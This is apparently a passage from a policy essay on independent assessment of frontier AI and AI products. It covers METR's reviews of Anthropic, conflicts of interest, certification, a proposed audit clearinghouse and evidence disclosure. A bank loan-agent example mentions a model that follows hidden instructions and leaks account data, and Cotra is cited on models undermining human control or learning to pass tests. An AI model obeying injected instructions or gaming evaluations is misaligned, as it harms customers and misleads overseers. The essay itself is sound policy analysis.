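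The remaining support also weakens with time, because developers keep making models more capable. In November, METR had much deeper access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined a different danger, AI automating research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

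In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's February report that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

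A summary such as "METR agrees that the risk is low" would be accurate for all three reviews but would omit the reasons for that conclusion, which a relying party most needs. The bank can face the same problem. Suppose a tester concludes that the loan agent is unlikely to leak account histories because the lookup tool opens only the current applicant's account, although the model still follows some hidden instructions. If the vendor later lets the tool open a spouse's account for joint applications, the conclusion no longer holds, even though the model hasn't changed. The bank should therefore ask which reason the conclusion depends on and add any change affecting that reason to the list of events that trigger a new test.

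Jurkovic and colleagues based the October review solely on Anthropic's internal report and called it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. When a company can veto publication, an unfavourable review is more convincing than a favourable one, because readers never learn about the reviews the company blocks.

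### Can METR be independent of Anthropic?

Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, considers METR too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it.

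The objection about authority is correct. METR can publish a criticism but cannot stop a release. Gyges quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, comparing embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and this comparison might lead people to think METR has more power than it does. The objection about ties is harder to settle. METR's three reviews were critical, which suggests that friendship has not silenced it. But friendship might affect which faults a reviewer looks for, and readers could not detect that from the published text. Few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those have worked together, so a strict rule on social ties would leave developers with very few assessors.

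### Disclosure and professional standards

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many assessor organisations are small, and so can easily become financially dependent on the AI companies whose products they evaluate.

Desai, whose firm sells AI audits, says assessors should disclose relevant commercial relationships before work begins, document how they manage conflicts of interest, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review. Desai also distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand attacks, from assurance professionals, who are used to examining controls and evidence, and argues that neither group is automatically qualified to assess a whole AI system. A buyer could already ask for all of this at little cost.

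However, disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. A bank that learns its vendor provides 40% of the testing firm's income knows it should be suspicious, but it still doesn't know what the firm left out. Professional rules can also fail. As Oliver points out, only a licensed accounting firm can issue a SOC 2 report, and the AICPA already had independence rules when the Delve drafts appeared. If the allegations are true, those rules weren't enforced.

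The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examines the argument for making it a profession. The UK government moved in that direction with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). The roadmap set out plans for an £11 million innovation fund, and for a code of ethics and a skills framework as steps towards certifying individual assessors.

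Certifying people would help a bank that can't judge testers for itself, but a certified assessor would still take payment from the company being assessed. The necessary skills also change quickly, and an assessor who qualified on the attacks of 2025 might know little about those of 2027. The roadmap had a commercial aim too. The department counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, worth about £1 billion in 2024, and projected growth of about 30% a year, to £18.8 billion by 2035, if the barriers to AI adoption came down. A government hoping for that growth has some reason to keep entry to the market easy. The government that published the roadmap has since left office, so its plans may not survive.

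### Taking the choice of assessor away from the developer

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors and assign them to audits, funded by a fee on developers that opt in. A developer could no longer choose a lenient auditor, and an auditor would not lose the next job for reporting bad results.

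There is good evidence for this idea from outside AI. In 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published a two-year field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories chose and paid their own auditors, as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had engineers repeat some of their measurements. The auditors chosen by factories tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The assigned auditors gave far fewer false passes, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

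The result may not fully apply to AI. An engineer can return to the same chimney and measure it again, so a false reading is easy to expose. But if an auditor reports that 300 attacks failed, repeating those attacks would confirm the count without showing whether a better tester would have succeeded. To find that out, a clearinghouse would need to send a second team to try its own attacks, which costs about as much as the first audit.

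Another weakness is that the fee is opt-in, so developers could stay out. According to the proposal, recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, yet the clearinghouse would be under direct government oversight. Leaving the technical judgement to private auditors reduces this risk, but whoever controls accreditation could still exclude a troublesome firm. Assigning auditors also achieves little if only three firms in the country can do the work and two of them already advise the developer.

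A neutral assessor can also examine the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed scheme could miss the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is New York City's audit law for hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. In 2025, the organisation advised matching an assessment's independence and specificity to its goals, without letting specificity crowd out broader inquiry. But broad inquiries are expensive and hard to compare. A bank choosing between two vendors may learn more from the same narrow attack test on both than from two wide-ranging assessments.

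### Publishing the evidence

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that "auditing" is yet the right word for the largest risks. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about the danger of losing control of AI, so an auditor has nothing definite to verify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and training may have taught models to do well on the available tests. Cotra would rather the evidence were public, where it can help develop safety standards, than have everyone rely on the private judgement of a few evaluators.

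Publishing some of the evidence would help attackers or rival developers. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's research-acceleration assessment because of concern about rivals. Developers could publish more than they do, but probably not everything an evaluator needs.

Cotra's objection is weaker for the loan agent. Anyone can check whether it emailed a stranger's account history, and calling that a failure takes no new science. Buyers of such products could deal with the payment problem themselves. The EU's rules for financial institutions allow pooled tests, in which several customers of one supplier share an assessor. If twenty banks split a $200,000 test of the vendor's agent, each pays $10,000, and the banks choose the testers. Each bank would still need a shorter test of its own set-up.
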